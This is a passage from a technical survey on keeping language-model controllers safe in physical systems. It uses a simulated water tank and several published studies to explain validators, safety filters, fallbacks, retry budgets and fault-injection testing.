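$$w_{\text{new}} = (1-\beta)\, w_{\text{old}} + \beta\, \hat{w}$$

If three channels start with equal weights and the model outputs 3, −1 and 1, clipping gives 3, 0 and 1, and dividing by the sum gives 0.75, 0 and 0.25. Smoothing with $\beta = 0.5$, the value used in the experiments, then gives weights of 0.54, 0.17 and 0.29. The second channel has lost half its weight, and the system reports no error even if the minus sign was a mistake.

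The harm is limited because the optimiser scales its power levels down whenever they exceed the budget, so no set of weights can break the power limit. If a call fails, the optimiser continues with the last weights. Wadayama did not test these safeguards separately or count malformed replies, so the experiments don't show how often the safeguards were needed.

Smoothing would be riskier for the tank. Suppose the heater is at 100%, the water is at 88.5 °C, and the model outputs 0% twice. With $\beta = 0.5$, the heater runs at 50% and then at 25%, and the water reaches 90.3 °C. If a builder smooths commands, the physical check has to come after the smoothing, so that it applies to the level the heater will receive.

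Tolerance is easier to justify when a person reviews the result. *Chat2SPaT* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to turn an engineer's description of a traffic-signal plan into JSON. Scripts then correct the model's typical errors, calculate the timings, and warn the engineer about conflicting movements or pedestrian intervals that are too short. The plans were right for more than 94% of the 306 test descriptions. A legal plan that the engineer didn't ask for can still pass these checks. The engineer has time to notice the mistake before the plan goes to a junction, whereas the tank's loop has only ten seconds and no reviewer.

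### Language models as validators

Some designs use a second language model to check the first one's commands. Vyas and Mercangöz (2025), in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, did this with two small laboratory heaters, one with a fan blowing on it. One model proposed the power for both heaters. A second judged whether the proposal would bring the average temperature closer to the target, and a third checked the power limits. If the proposal failed either check, further models revised it.

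The average temperature error on the real heaters was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with a PID controller. The gap was wider in simulation, where the average error was 0.62 degrees with GPT-3.5, 0.82 with GPT-4o and 0.21 with PID. Both language models are old, and a current one would probably do better.

The process was also slow. On the real heaters, the models took 34 seconds on average, and 73 at worst, to agree on a command meant to run for 30 seconds. The run with GPT-3.5 had 39 revisions for temperature and 20 for power. Vyas and Mercangöz attribute part of the delay to the heaters, which kept running on the old command during the discussion, so the actual temperatures no longer matched those the models were using.

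Accuracy is a more serious problem for a validator. In one test, the heat equations gave a rise of 0.5 degrees between the 3rd and 30th seconds, while the language model predicted 3.7. It had calculated the whole period in one step and ignored the heat that escapes. If the target were 1.3 degrees above the current temperature, a command that adds 0.5 degrees would bring the temperature closer to the target, but a validator that predicts 3.7 would reject it for overshooting. A few lines of code can solve the same equations correctly in well under a millisecond.

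The power validator's stated goal is also inconsistent with the other prompts. It is to accept values from 0 to 30, with no unit, while the other prompts give the limit as 0.3 watts. This mistake may never have affected a run, because the validator's task description also mentions a checking tool and separate limits. In ordinary code, every check would read the limit from one constant. When the system ran out of permitted revisions, it applied the best action available, so a command that had failed validation could still reach the heaters.

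A validating model can also return an invalid output, and it may miss the same errors as the first model. It could still be useful for checks that are hard to code, such as whether the readings an explanation refers to were in the prompt. In that role, it should be able to reject a command but not reverse another check's rejection. Deterministic checks should come last, and no model should be able to overrule them.

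### Safety filters

The tank's ninth check is a safety filter, which uses a model of the physical system to block or alter commands that would lead to an unsafe state. At 88 °C the tank's margin below its limit is 2 °C. Suppose one step may use at most half the margin. The temperature may then rise by at most 1 °C:

$$0.04 \times \text{heater\_pct} - 0.6 \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \text{heater\_pct} \le 40$$

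If the model asks for 80%, the water would reach 90.6 °C, so the filter cuts the command to 40%. For any temperature $T$ with the valve open, the limit is

$$\text{heater\_pct} \le 15 + 12.5\,(90 - T)$$

| Temperature | Margin | Largest rise allowed | Highest heater level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 10 °C | 5 °C | 100% (no restriction) |
| 84 °C | 6 °C | 3 °C | 90% |
| 86 °C | 4 °C | 2 °C | 65% |
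| 88 °C | 2 °C | 1 °C | 40% |
| 89 °C | 1 °C | 0.5 °C | 27.5% |
| 90 °C | 0 °C | 0 °C | 15% |

The filter leaves commands unchanged below 83.2 °C. Above that, the permitted level falls smoothly to 15%, which holds the tank steady. The simpler rule given earlier, which only keeps the next step at or below 90 °C, would allow 65% at 88 °C and bring the water to the limit. Letting each step use at most half the remaining margin leaves some room for error.

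Control engineers call the general method a control barrier function. As Du and Chan describe it, the engineer defines a margin $m(x)$ that is positive or zero in every safe state $x$, and requires that the margin never shrink too fast:

$$\dot{m}(x) \ge -\alpha(m(x))$$

Here $\dot{m}$ is the margin's rate of change and $\alpha$ is a function that increases with the margin and is zero when the margin is zero. The filter chooses the command closest to the requested one among those that satisfy this inequality. The tank's rule is a discrete-time version of this inequality, with $\alpha$ equal to half the margin.

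The guarantee depends on several facts about the plant:

- **The heater's power.** Suppose the heater is 25% stronger than the formula assumes, so the true coefficient is 0.05. Starting from 88 °C at the filter's limit, the water passes 90 °C on the third step and settles at 90.24 °C.
- **The true temperature.** If the sensor reads 1 °C low, the filter lets the water approach 91 °C.
- **The state of the valve.** The formula holds only with the valve open. If all the cooling comes from water flowing in and the valve sticks shut, 40% warms the tank by 1.6 °C instead of 1 °C.
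- **Delays.** Suppose the heating element stays hot for one more step after running at full power. A tank at 88 °C would then warm by another 3.4 °C whatever the next command was.

A builder can allow for the first two errors by lowering the limit in the code, for example to 88.5 °C. Accounting for the delay requires a better model, because the danger depends on the last command as well as the temperature.

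This last case shows why a filter has to act early. In Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, the safety of a state depends on the best that any controller could do from there:

$$V = \max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{t \ge 0} \; \ell(s_t)$$

Here $\ell(s_t)$ is the distance from failure at time $t$. The inner minimum is the smallest distance reached under a given way of acting, and the outer maximum is the largest value of that minimum over all ways of acting. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, so the filter must intervene while $V$ is still positive.

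Pandya and colleagues divide a safety filter into a monitor that judges each proposed action, a fallback policy that supplies a safe alternative, and a rule for switching between them. They criticise guardrails that only refuse unsafe outputs, because refusal can itself be dangerous. A car heading for an obstacle will hit it if the software blocks a bad steering command without replacing it.

### From bounded errors to bounded deviations

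A safety filter keeps the system away from a limit. A separate argument is meant to show that a model's mistakes can't push the system far from where it should be. It extends the earlier bound on the effect of one wrong command to many steps in which the model sets the target for a conventional controller.

Suppose a conventional controller on the tank closes 30% of the gap to its target temperature at each step. The right target is $s$, but the model writes $s + \delta_k$ at step $k$. If $e_k$ is the difference between the water temperature and $s$, then

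$$e_{k+1} = 0.7\, e_k + 0.3\, \delta_k$$

If the model's error never exceeds $D$, repeating this step gives

$$|e_k| \le 0.7^k\, |e_0| + D$$

The first term fades with time and the second stays. A tank that starts 10 °C too cold, with a model that errs by at most 2 °C, is within 2.3 °C of the right temperature after ten steps. (A tank that starts too warm takes longer, because it can't cool by more than 0.6 °C per step.)

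A system with this property is called input-to-state stable. The general definition used by Du and Chan has the same two parts, one that depends on the starting state and fades, and one that depends on the largest disturbance $d$:

$$\|x(t)\| \le \beta(\|x(0)\|, t) + \gamma\!\left(\sup_{\tau \le t} \|d(\tau)\|\right)$$

The argument rests on assumptions that a builder has to check:

- **The inner controller is stable without the model.** If the heater simply stays at a level 5 points too high and nothing responds to the temperature, the water warms by 0.2 °C per step, which is 12 °C in ten minutes.
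- **Small errors have small effects.** This is true of a temperature target but not of a valve position, where one wrong word changes the whole situation.
- **The model's errors have a known bound.** Du and Chan allow a bound that holds only with a certain probability, but they warn that large errors may not be rare. A validator can impose a firm bound. If it accepts only targets from 65 to 85 °C and the right target is also in that range, the error can't exceed 20 °C.
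- **The model updates its target often enough.** The longer an old target stays in force, the larger the possible deviation.

A bounded deviation can still be unsafe. With errors of up to 2 °C, a target of 75 °C keeps the water well below its limit, but a target of 89 °C doesn't, so the loop still needs a safety filter. Du and Chan also found that hardly any published system with a language model in the loop has a stability proof.

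### How well filters work in simulation

The tank's physics fits on one line, but a car in traffic needs a learned model. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Reason–Imagine–Act*, trained one that predicts the next second of simulated traffic. At each step a language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes or slowing down. The software then tries several versions of it in the learned model, for example soft, medium and hard braking, and gives each a penalty. If $d$ is the smallest predicted distance to another road user in metres, the main part of the penalty is

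$$100 \cdot [d < 3] + \max(0,\, 8 - d)^2$$

The bracket equals 1 if the distance is under 3 metres and 0 otherwise. A version that stays 5 metres away has a penalty of 9, and one that comes within 2.5 metres has a penalty of 130. Another term penalises drifting out of the lane. The version with the lowest penalty goes to a conventional driving controller, and fixed rules can override it with an emergency brake.

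Over 1,000 simulated trips, the average share of the route completed rose from 61% to 80% when the researchers added the predictions, and hard braking fell from 207 to 25 events per route. Collisions fell from four trips (0.40%) to two (0.20%), a difference that could easily be chance. The driving controller also received four warnings from the learned model, such as the time to a collision ahead, so the choice between versions may not account for the whole improvement.

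The check covers only what its penalty measures, which does not include stop signs, and violations at stop signs rose from 0.01 to 0.09 per route. The prediction also covers only one second. A car at 50 km/h needs about two seconds of firm braking to stop, so a crash can become unavoidable before it appears in the prediction. Some commands skip the comparison. If a manoeuvre has no list of versions, the software carries it out as proposed, and if the prediction fails, it uses the middle version. A stricter design would treat a failed check as a rejection.

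*SafeTap*, by Rodríguez and Sánchez, builds a filter from logical rules instead of predictions. A simulated four-legged robot receives commands in plain language, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates into a 17-bit code for gait, speed and posture. The rules forbid, for example, galloping on steep slopes or exceeding speed level 3 on slippery ground. Before the robot starts, a program turns the rules into a "shield", a table of states and permitted responses. The shield keeps track of relevant past events, so it can also enforce rules about sequences, such as slowing down after a fast run.

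The researchers ran each set-up for 480,000 steps across four versions of the robot.

| Source of the commands | Violations without shield | Violations with shield |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 495 | 0 |
| A language model | 560 | 0 |
| A language model that reads explanations of past corrections | 356 | 0 |

The zero violation counts show that the shield works as designed, but they are little evidence of safety beyond its rules. The test counted violations of the rules the shield enforces, so any correctly built shield would score zero. The shield would still allow a gallop on a steep slope if the sensors reported the slope as flat.

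Another test used irrelevant commands such as "Let's dance like a kangaroo." Every command became a valid code, partly because ordinary software corrected the fields, yet 123 of the resulting actions were unsafe without the shield. With the shield, no actions were unsafe, but the average speed fell from 10.95 to 7.08. The shield intervened in about 7% of steps, which would be more than 11,000 of the 160,000 in this test. If interventions and unsafe actions were counted over the same kind of step, the shield changed many commands that would not have broken any rule. The study reports 104 moments of physical instability without the shield but gives no figure with it, so we don't know whether the robot became steadier.

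The shield took about 0.1 milliseconds per step, which is plausible for a table lookup. The 3.6 milliseconds reported for the language model is implausibly fast for a model of that size, so the study doesn't show that the whole loop could run at its stated rate of 50 steps a second.

Pandya and colleagues propose a filter that learns, by trial and error in simulation, which actions lead to later failures such as collisions and bankruptcies. It needs no hand-written rules or separate penalty for each hazard. They tested it on self-driving, online shopping and advice to human drivers, and report that it detected danger more accurately than guardrails that classify text, without making the agents worse at their tasks. The same filter can protect different language models because it doesn't need access to their weights.

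In exchange, the builder gives up the guarantee, because the trained filter only approximates $V$ and may be wrong in situations that were rare in training. The filter also works from a text description of the world, so it can't respond to an obstacle that the description leaves out. The tank's formula has a similar weakness, since it would approve 40% at a reading of 88 °C even if the sensor had come loose and the water was already boiling.

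## Acting when an output is rejected

When the validator rejects a command, the heater stays at its previous level until some code writes a new command, so doing nothing is a decision to keep that level. Builders can choose from seven common responses, and most loops combine several.

| Response | Safe when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | There is time, and the failure was a random slip | The same prompt produces the same fault |
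| Ask again with the error message | There is time, and the message contains something the model lacked | The second reply uses up the fallback's time |
| Keep the last command | The system changes slowly and is far from its limits | The command goes out of date |
| Use a fixed default | One command is harmless in every state | The default does no useful work |
| Switch to a conventional controller | Its sensor readings are current and correct | It shares the fault that stopped the model |
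| Stop | The system is safe at rest | Stopping is itself harmful, as for a car in fast traffic |
| Call a person | The system can wait safely for minutes | Nobody answers in time |

### Keeping the last command

Suppose the tank is at 80 °C, the target is 86 °C, and the model correctly sets the heater to 80%. The water warms by 2.6 °C per step and reaches 85.2 °C after two steps, when the model would normally reduce the power. If every later output is invalid and the heater stays at 80%, the water reaches 87.8 °C on the third step and 90.4 °C on the fourth, which takes the tank past its limit 40 seconds after the original command.

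With the valve open, the number of steps for which a heater level $h$ above 15% can safely stay in force is

$$k \le \frac{90 - T}{0.04h - 0.6}$$

This gives three steps at 80 °C and 80%, and 90 steps, or 15 minutes, at 72 °C and 20%. Keeping the last command can therefore be reasonable if the code calculates this limit each time and switches to another response before reaching it.

Sending the old command through the validator again in every cycle also helps. At 85.2 °C the safety filter described earlier would reduce the 80% to 75%, and one step later to 45%. The water would then approach 90 °C without passing it.

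None of this code runs if the computer crashes. A timer in the heater's own electronics can still switch the heater off when no command has arrived for 30 seconds.

### How many retries fit

If $P$ is the sampling period, $L$ the time for one reply, $c$ the time for the checks and the fallback, and $r$ the number of retries, the loop needs

$$(r + 1)L + c \le P$$

If the loop has a period of 10 seconds, each reply takes 4 seconds and everything else takes 1 second, there is time for only one retry. Reply times vary, so the code also has to check the elapsed time before retrying. If the first reply takes 6 seconds, a retry would probably finish too late, and the loop should go straight to the fallback.

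A retry should start from a new sensor reading. Its answer arrives 8 seconds after the first request, so a reading that was 3 seconds old at that request would be 11 seconds old by then, too old for the validator.

Suppose 1% of the model's outputs for the tank are invalid. If retries fail independently, 0.01% of decisions go to the fallback after one retry, or about one a day. If half of the failures recur on the retry, 0.5% do, or about 43 a day.

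A longer deadline allows more retries, but these may not help with failures that recur. If 1% of first outputs are rejected and one retry fixes half of them, the loop uses its fallback for 0.5% of requests. If the remaining failures recur on every attempt, further retries leave that rate unchanged. If each retry has an independent 50% chance of failing, a second retry lowers the rate to 0.25%. A builder can tell these cases apart by replaying saved failures several times offline.

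Whether a retry is worth the time depends largely on why the output failed. If a model that rarely wraps its output in a code fence does so once, a plain retry may fix it. If the model issues a command to close a locked valve, the retry needs an error message saying that the valve is locked. Repeating the same request is unlikely to help after a refusal or an answer cut off at its length limit, and a timeout has usually left no time for a retry.

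The code should generate a short error message. Including the rejected answer is risky because, in the early spacecraft experiments, a wrong first function call in the history tended to lead to more wrong calls.

### Evidence on retries

There is little published evidence on how often a retry works in a control loop. The clearest measurements come from *Decoupled Intelligence* (Li and Ke, 2026), in which language models set up traffic simulations from plain-language requests. The models build a road network, add vehicles, run the simulation and analyse the results. If a step fails, the software adds the error to the prompt and the models plan again. A task counts as successful if the finished simulation runs without errors.

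| Tasks | Success, no repair | Success, up to one repair | Success, up to two repairs | Average tokens, none to two repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 90% | 80% | 90% | 4,969 to 6,753 |
| Intermediate | 30% | 50% | 50% | 3,602 to 8,485 |
| Complex | 30% | 50% | 50% | 3,982 to 9,214 |

On the harder tasks, allowing one repair raised success by 20 percentage points, but allowing a second added nothing, as we would expect if some failures recur on every attempt. Allowing two repairs also more than doubled the number of tokens.

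Allowing one repair lowered success on the simple tasks. Li and Ke explain that the model analysing the results sometimes mistook a harmless warning about having no vehicles for a serious failure, so the loop tried to repair something that already worked. In a control loop, deterministic code should therefore decide whether to retry.

These results are weak evidence about rates. The benchmark has 30 tasks in three levels, so if the levels are equal in size, a difference of 10 percentage points is one task. Li and Ke also don't explain why the repair test started from only 30%, when the system succeeded on 100% of intermediate tasks and 90% of complex ones in another test in the same study. Many of the errors involved the simulated roads and routes, and such errors are harder to fix than a missing brace.

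Verma's formatting study gives indirect evidence that retries can fix a format error. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrapped its output in a code fence on every first attempt, but on one set of questions only 49% of all attempts had a fence, so fewer than half of the retries on those questions had one. Repeating a prompt that had failed every time would be very unlikely to produce this result, so something in the retry must have caused the change.

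### Changing something before asking again

When a model always picks its most likely token, sending the same prompt again will usually produce the same answer. In *GUIDER 2.0*, Contreras, Chiou and colleagues (2026) used a small local model with this setting to choose targets for simulated robots from a list. If the reply had the wrong form or named an unavailable target, the code added the validation error to the prompt and asked again with the same list. Adding the error changed the prompt, so the model could give a different answer.

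Contreras and colleagues allowed the language model six attempts to produce a valid output. Accepted calls took 0.23 seconds on average for a wheeled robot and 0.09 seconds for an arm, so six attempts at that speed would take less than 1.5 seconds. After six failures, the code passed no target to the motion planner. That was acceptable because they used the model only to generate training data, but a live control loop would still have needed a command.

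Chattopadhayay and Halder change the sampling temperature instead. Their agent first queries GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.3. If the parser finds no action, the agent queries it once more at temperature zero, and if that fails, it takes a fixed default action. The second query can help if random sampling caused the first failure, but not if the model's most likely answer is itself malformed. A third query at temperature zero would probably add little.

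The study doesn't report a fallback rate, but its call counts suggest how often the agent needed a second request. Each episode simulated an attack on six networked machines and allowed 30 decisions. The agent averaged 32.7 calls per episode when the prompt contained calculated probabilities, 30.8 when it contained only the latest observation, and 30.0 when the model kept its own written summary. If every episode ran to its full length and all the extra calls were second requests, about 9%, 3% and 0% of first answers were invalid. The model and parser were the same in all three versions, so the difference would come from the prompts.

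### Choosing a default

A fixed default works well when one action is always harmless and carries only a small penalty. Another of Chattopadhayay and Halder's tests, the Tiger problem, has such an action. An agent faces two doors, one of which hides a tiger. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door without the tiger and loses 100 for opening the other. It loses 1 point for listening, which indicates the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. The default is to listen, which changes nothing and gives the agent more information for its next decision.

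Even a good default gives poor results if the loop uses it all the time. In this test, where later points count for less, an agent that listened for all 20 steps would score −12.8. That is slightly worse than the −12.0 for an agent that opened a door immediately, and far below the 3.1 for the agent that received calculated probabilities.

The two obvious defaults for the tank are setting the heater to 15% and switching it off. The 15% setting holds the temperature steady only when the valve is open. With the valve shut and no other cooling, it takes the tank from 80 °C past its limit in under three minutes. Switching the heater off is safer when the valve's state is uncertain, but if the valve is open, the water cools by 3.6 °C a minute.

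A conventional controller can keep the process working instead of just keeping it safe. The rule

$$\text{heater\_pct} = 15 + 7.5\,(\text{target} - T)$$

closes 30% of the gap to the target at each step, as long as the valve is open and the result is between 0 and 100. At 72 °C with a target of 75 °C, it gives 37.5%. The command then goes through the validator like any other, so the code must also keep within the limit of a 50-point rise. If the temperature reading is missing, this rule can't work either, and the heater should go off.

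The code can calculate this fallback command before it sends the first request to the model. If there is still no valid command after 9 seconds, the loop writes the fallback command.

### Falling back to a plan that the software has already scored

A loop that asks the model to choose among several plans may already have a good fallback. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (Chowdhury and Li, 2026) uses such a loop to restore electricity after an outage. At each step the system can reconnect customers, repair a line, close a switch or start a generator. A language model proposes several plans of three to six steps, and ordinary code tests each plan on a copy of the simulated network. In a second call, the model picks one of the tested plans, and the system carries out that plan's first step.

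If the model's choice is missing or invalid, the code picks the plan with the highest score:

$$S = \lambda_1 L_w + \lambda_2 N_{\text{crit}} - \lambda_3 V_{\text{viol}} - \lambda_4 I_{\text{viol}}$$

Here $L_w$ is the restored load weighted by priority, $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the number of restored critical loads, such as those providing essential services, and the last two terms penalise voltages and line currents outside their limits. The operator sets the weights $\lambda$. The tests have already produced the other quantities, so this fallback takes almost no extra time. If the model proposes no plans, the code builds them from the list of currently possible actions.

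The score alone doesn't guarantee a safe plan, because a large restored load could outweigh a voltage violation. The system therefore runs a final power-flow check and undoes any action that fails it.

On the largest test network, none of the GPT-5.4 replies was invalid, so the fallback never ran there. The tests covered 25 outages, each with a limit of 10 steps and again with 15, which allows at most 625 choices between plans. Even if failures are independent, the 95% upper bound on the rate of invalid choices is therefore no lower than about 0.5%. The study also doesn't test the fallback on its own, running the highest-scoring plan every time. That would have shown how much the model's choices add and how much performance the system loses when it falls back.

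### ThermoLLM, a controller that never retries

ThermoLLM, Bhatt and colleagues' controller for a five-zone office, does not retry when an output is rejected. Requests take 4.1 seconds on average, so there is time for more than 200 in each 15-minute interval.

The model receives the current readings, a description of how the zones and equipment are connected, and the last ten steps of history. It writes a plan for the next 75 minutes with a justification for each zone, but the controller applies only the first 15 minutes and then requests a new plan.

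Before applying anything, the code checks the complete reply:

- The reply must be readable JSON with no missing values.
- Each heating setpoint must lie between 12.0 and 23.25 °C.
- Each cooling setpoint must lie between 23.25 and 30.0 °C.
- Each heating setpoint must be below the cooling setpoint for the same zone.

The two ranges meet at 23.25 °C, so a pair that passes the range checks can break the last rule only if both values are exactly 23.25 °C.

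If any part of the reply is faulty, the controller rejects all of it and uses fixed rules for that interval, so one bad setpoint also discards the settings for the other four zones. An error in the part of the plan for an hour later would apparently have the same effect, although the controller would never have applied that part. Rejecting the whole reply wastes valid settings, but it avoids combining settings from two controllers in zones that exchange heat. The code also forces the setpoints from the fixed rules into the permitted ranges and the right order.

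ThermoLLM's fallback rate was 0.0744% and varied by ±0.0245 percentage points between runs. At 672 decisions a week, this is about one fallback every two weeks. A retry could have avoided at most one 15-minute interval of rule-based control in that time, which is a good argument for leaving it out and keeping the loop simple.

The study compares ThermoLLM with DARLIN, an earlier controller that searches 5,092 research papers and has a language model summarise what it finds before choosing setpoints. DARLIN's fallback rate was 0.1181%, or about one fallback every nine days, and its requests took 6.2 seconds on average. Its fallback rate varied by ±0.0881 percentage points between runs, so the difference between the two controllers' rates could easily be due to chance. Even if each of the seven runs covered all six combinations of city and season, there would have been only about 21 fallbacks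 for ThermoLLM and 33 for DARLIN.

No request to the model's server failed in these runs, so the effect of a long outage was not tested. If the fallback rules perform like the study's separate rule-based controller, they may be adequate for 15 minutes but poor for a week. In Chicago in January, that controller left occupied rooms outside the comfort range 62% of the time, compared with 5% for ThermoLLM. In Arizona in June, it did slightly better than ThermoLLM on comfort, at 8.0% compared with 9.7%, but used more energy.

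### A sequence of fallbacks for robots

A moving robot may need several responses in order. Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, describe a controller that considers several candidate movements at a time. A learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk, and a safety filter removes any that break fixed rules about collisions, joint limits or stability. If no candidate is left, the controller has four responses:

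1. Stop, using a braking movement that engineers have verified in advance.
2. Back up to the last position from which an acceptable movement existed.
3. Plan again with more candidates and a shorter horizon.
4. Ask a person to take over, and save the recorded data for later study.

According to the paper, the controller tries these responses in order until one succeeds. Since the verified stop should always be available, the later responses presumably get the robot moving again after it has stopped. The same sequence would suit malformed text, although in this study only the safety filter triggers it.

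Stopping is reliable here because the filter accepts a movement only if the robot could still brake safely at the end of it. The equivalent check for the tank is whether the water would stay below 90 °C if the heater were switched off right after the proposed command. With the slow-cooling heating element described earlier, one step of full power at 85 °C would fail this check because the water would still reach 91.8 °C.

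Zhong and colleagues tested the controller in simulation, with 600 attempts at manipulation tasks for each version.

| Version | Task success | Collision | Stuck | Person intervened | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or ranking | 54% | 18% | 12% | 21% | 0% |
| Filter only | 55% | 4% | 17% | 15% | 11% |
| Filter and ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 12% | 8% |
| Random choice of movement | 31% | 7% | 22% | 29% | 12% |

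The filter alone prevented most collisions but left the robot stuck more often. Adding the ranking reduced both the fallbacks and how often the robot got stuck, so the ranking would be worth having even if the filter prevented every collision.

A low collision rate can be misleading, because a robot that never moved would have no collisions. The random version had fewer than half the collisions of the unfiltered robot, but it completed only 31% of its tasks and needed a person more often than any other version in the table. Zhong and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how often a system uses each fallback alongside its collision rate.

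When only the ranking is late, the controller responds more mildly by continuing with the unranked movements. It still applies the safety filter, which takes 14 milliseconds and always runs on the robot. With the ranking on a nearby server, 0.4% of decisions reportedly missed a 300-millisecond limit. This is hard to reconcile with the study's other timings, in which the slowest 1% of decisions took at least 310 milliseconds.

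### When the fallback causes the problem

Two sound controllers can work badly together if control alternates between them. Suppose an operator raises the tank's target to 84 °C in the prompt, but the fallback's target stays at 75 °C. At 80 °C, the model sets the heater to 45% and the fallback sets it to zero. If every other output is invalid, the heater switches between 45% and zero every ten seconds, which wears out its switch and holds the tank at neither target.

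Both controllers should read the target from the same place. The loop can also stay with the fallback until the model has given five valid answers in a row, which the code logs but doesn't carry out. With 86 failures a day, waiting five extra steps after every isolated failure would put the tank under fallback control for about 5% of the day, so it makes more sense to wait only after a second failure within a minute.

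Several failures in a row are also a good reason to call a person. If 1% of outputs fail independently and the loop makes no retries, the chance that any three consecutive outputs all fail is one in a million, which on the tank means about once every 116 days. An alarm triggered by three consecutive failures would therefore rarely go off by chance, but it would go off within 30 seconds of an outage.

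A fallback that almost never runs can be broken for months without anyone noticing. Its code may use an old sensor name, or depend on the same network connection as the model. The loop can calculate the fallback's command in every cycle and log it beside the model's, which exposes missing readings and implausible values early. Checking that the loop switches to the fallback correctly still requires a test with deliberate failures.

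The model also needs a record of when the fallback has replaced its command. Suppose it outputs a command for 80% heater power, the validator rejects the reply because it arrived too late, and the fallback switches the heater off. The water cools by 0.6 °C instead of warming by 2.6 °C. If the history in the prompt still lists 80% as the last command, the heater appears to be failing, and the model may output a higher setting. ThermoLLM's prompt avoids this by including both the proposed settings and the ones the controller applied, although Bhatt and colleagues don't test how much this helps.

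Leaving the applied command and the current maximum out of the prompt could prevent the tank's control loop from recovering. Suppose the water is at 60 °C, the target is 75 °C, and one malformed output makes the fallback switch the heater off. In the next cycle the model outputs 100%, the value that the example in its prompt gives for 60 °C. The validator rejects this because the heater may rise by only 50 percentage points at a time, and the fallback keeps the heater off. This repeats every cycle while the water gets colder. To avoid this, the code has to put the applied command into the prompt and lower the stated maximum to 50%.

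## Testing the whole loop and deciding what authority the model gets

In the deadlock just described, the model, the validator and the fallback all work as designed and would pass separate tests. The fault is in how they interact, so only a test of the whole loop can find it. The parse rate doesn't reveal it either, because one malformed output in a day's 8,640 still gives a rate of 99.99%, even though the heater stays off and the water cools by 0.6 °C every ten seconds.

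### An acceptance test for the tank

The test runs the real parser, validator, safety filter and fallback against a simulated tank. Natural failures are too rare to wait for, so the builder adds a fault injector, a program that damages, delays or discards the model's replies on purpose.

*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) describes a fault injector for agents that use outside tools. For each call, it reads the request, determines whether to introduce a fault, forwards or alters the reply, and logs what it did. It uses a fixed random seed, so a second run produces the same faults. This injector alters tool replies before they reach the model, but in a control loop it would sit between the model and the parser and alter the model's output.

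| Test | What the builder does | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | Pass every reply through unchanged | Results match those without the injector |
| Logged failures | Feed in every saved invalid output | The loop rejects each one for the right reason |
| Invented failures | Send an output from each class of failure, in several tank states | The fallback writes a command within 10 seconds |
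| Valid but wrong | Send 80% at 88 °C | The heater gets at most 40% |
| Delay | Hold a reply for 12 seconds | The loop discards it when it arrives |
| Dropped reply | Discard a reply | The fallback takes over after 9 seconds |
| Burst | Fail 3, 10 and 360 replies in a row, starting at 85 °C with the water warming | The water stays below 90 °C and later returns to its target |
| Interrupted write | Set the heater but block the valve command | The heater drops to a level that suits the valve's real position |
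| New model version | Send the saved prompts to the new version | No class of failure becomes more common |

The delay test can expose a fault that a test of the validator alone would miss. If the code matches a late reply to the newest request instead of the request it answers, the old sensor reading looks fresh and passes the validator's age check. Giving each reply the same number as its request prevents this.

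The interrupted write comes from the list of faults in *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), which includes actions that partly succeed and then return an error. Suppose the tank's valve is closed and the model asks to open it and set the heater to 60%. The command is valid, but if only the heater setting goes through, the heater runs at three times its closed-valve limit. The code can avoid this by opening the valve and confirming its position before raising the heater setting.

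The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. A lost reply is almost harmless when the tank is steady at 72 °C, but not when it is at 85 °C and warming by 2.6 °C per step. *ContinuityBench* (2026), a test of switching between model providers, uses a fixed list that assigns a failure to one turn in each of 150 conversations. That turn is the most demanding one, where the user asks a question that depends on everything said before. Both systems being compared get the same failures, so neither can score better because its failures happened to be easier.

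The builder also has to check that each fault took effect. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), two of the four faults affected one tool, and they fired in only 71% and 74% of their trials because the agent didn't always call that tool. The researchers excluded every trial without a fault, leaving 1,694 of 1,920. Similarly, a locked valve on the tank has no effect in a run where the model never tries to move it. Counting that run as a success would make the loop look more robust than it is.

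The builder can create valid but wrong outputs with the method in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), which replaces a correct result with a well-formed wrong one.

In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) recommend replaying recorded fault scenarios every time the model is updated. The validator's verdict, rather than a comparison of wording, decides whether the new version passes, because two differently worded answers can contain the same command. They expect an update to break the output format more often than it harms the model's reasoning, though they give no data on this. The new version also has to control the simulated tank itself, because its commands would have led to different states from those in the recordings.

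Some test states should require the model not to intervene. In the tutorial's simulated mixing plant, a pump failure calls for a switch to the bypass pump, but a faulty sensor doesn't, because the main pump still works. A model that always intervened would score well on a test that contained only emergencies.

In every run, the builder records the highest temperature, the average distance from the target, the energy used, the number of heater switches and the time the loop takes to recover. The builder should run the fallback alone through the same schedule. If it does as well as the complete loop, there is little reason to include the model.

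### What an outsider needs to see

A reader who wasn't present at the test can judge it only if the test report contains:

- the output contract, the prompt, the sampling settings, the exact model version and the code of the parser and validator
- the number of decisions, the number of separate runs and their starting states
- counts for each class of invalid output before retries, with refusals, valid but wrong outputs and fallbacks counted separately
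- the list of injected faults, the seed, and how many of them fired
- the worst physical result as well as the average, with the pass marks that the builder set beforehand
- results for the fallback or another conventional controller under the same faults
- every excluded run and the reason for excluding it
- the raw outputs and their arrival times, so that someone else can count again.

Published studies often fall short of this. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* found that most of the 66 studies it reviewed relied on single runs and on commercial models that can change without notice. Only five reported the direct cost of using the model.

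### SIGMA, a test with simulated model failures

Payra, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *SIGMA*, report physical outcomes for four probabilities of model failure. SIGMA controls the traffic lights at a simulated four-way junction. A trained controller, which is not a language model, uses queues and waiting times to choose one of eight signal phases every 30 seconds.

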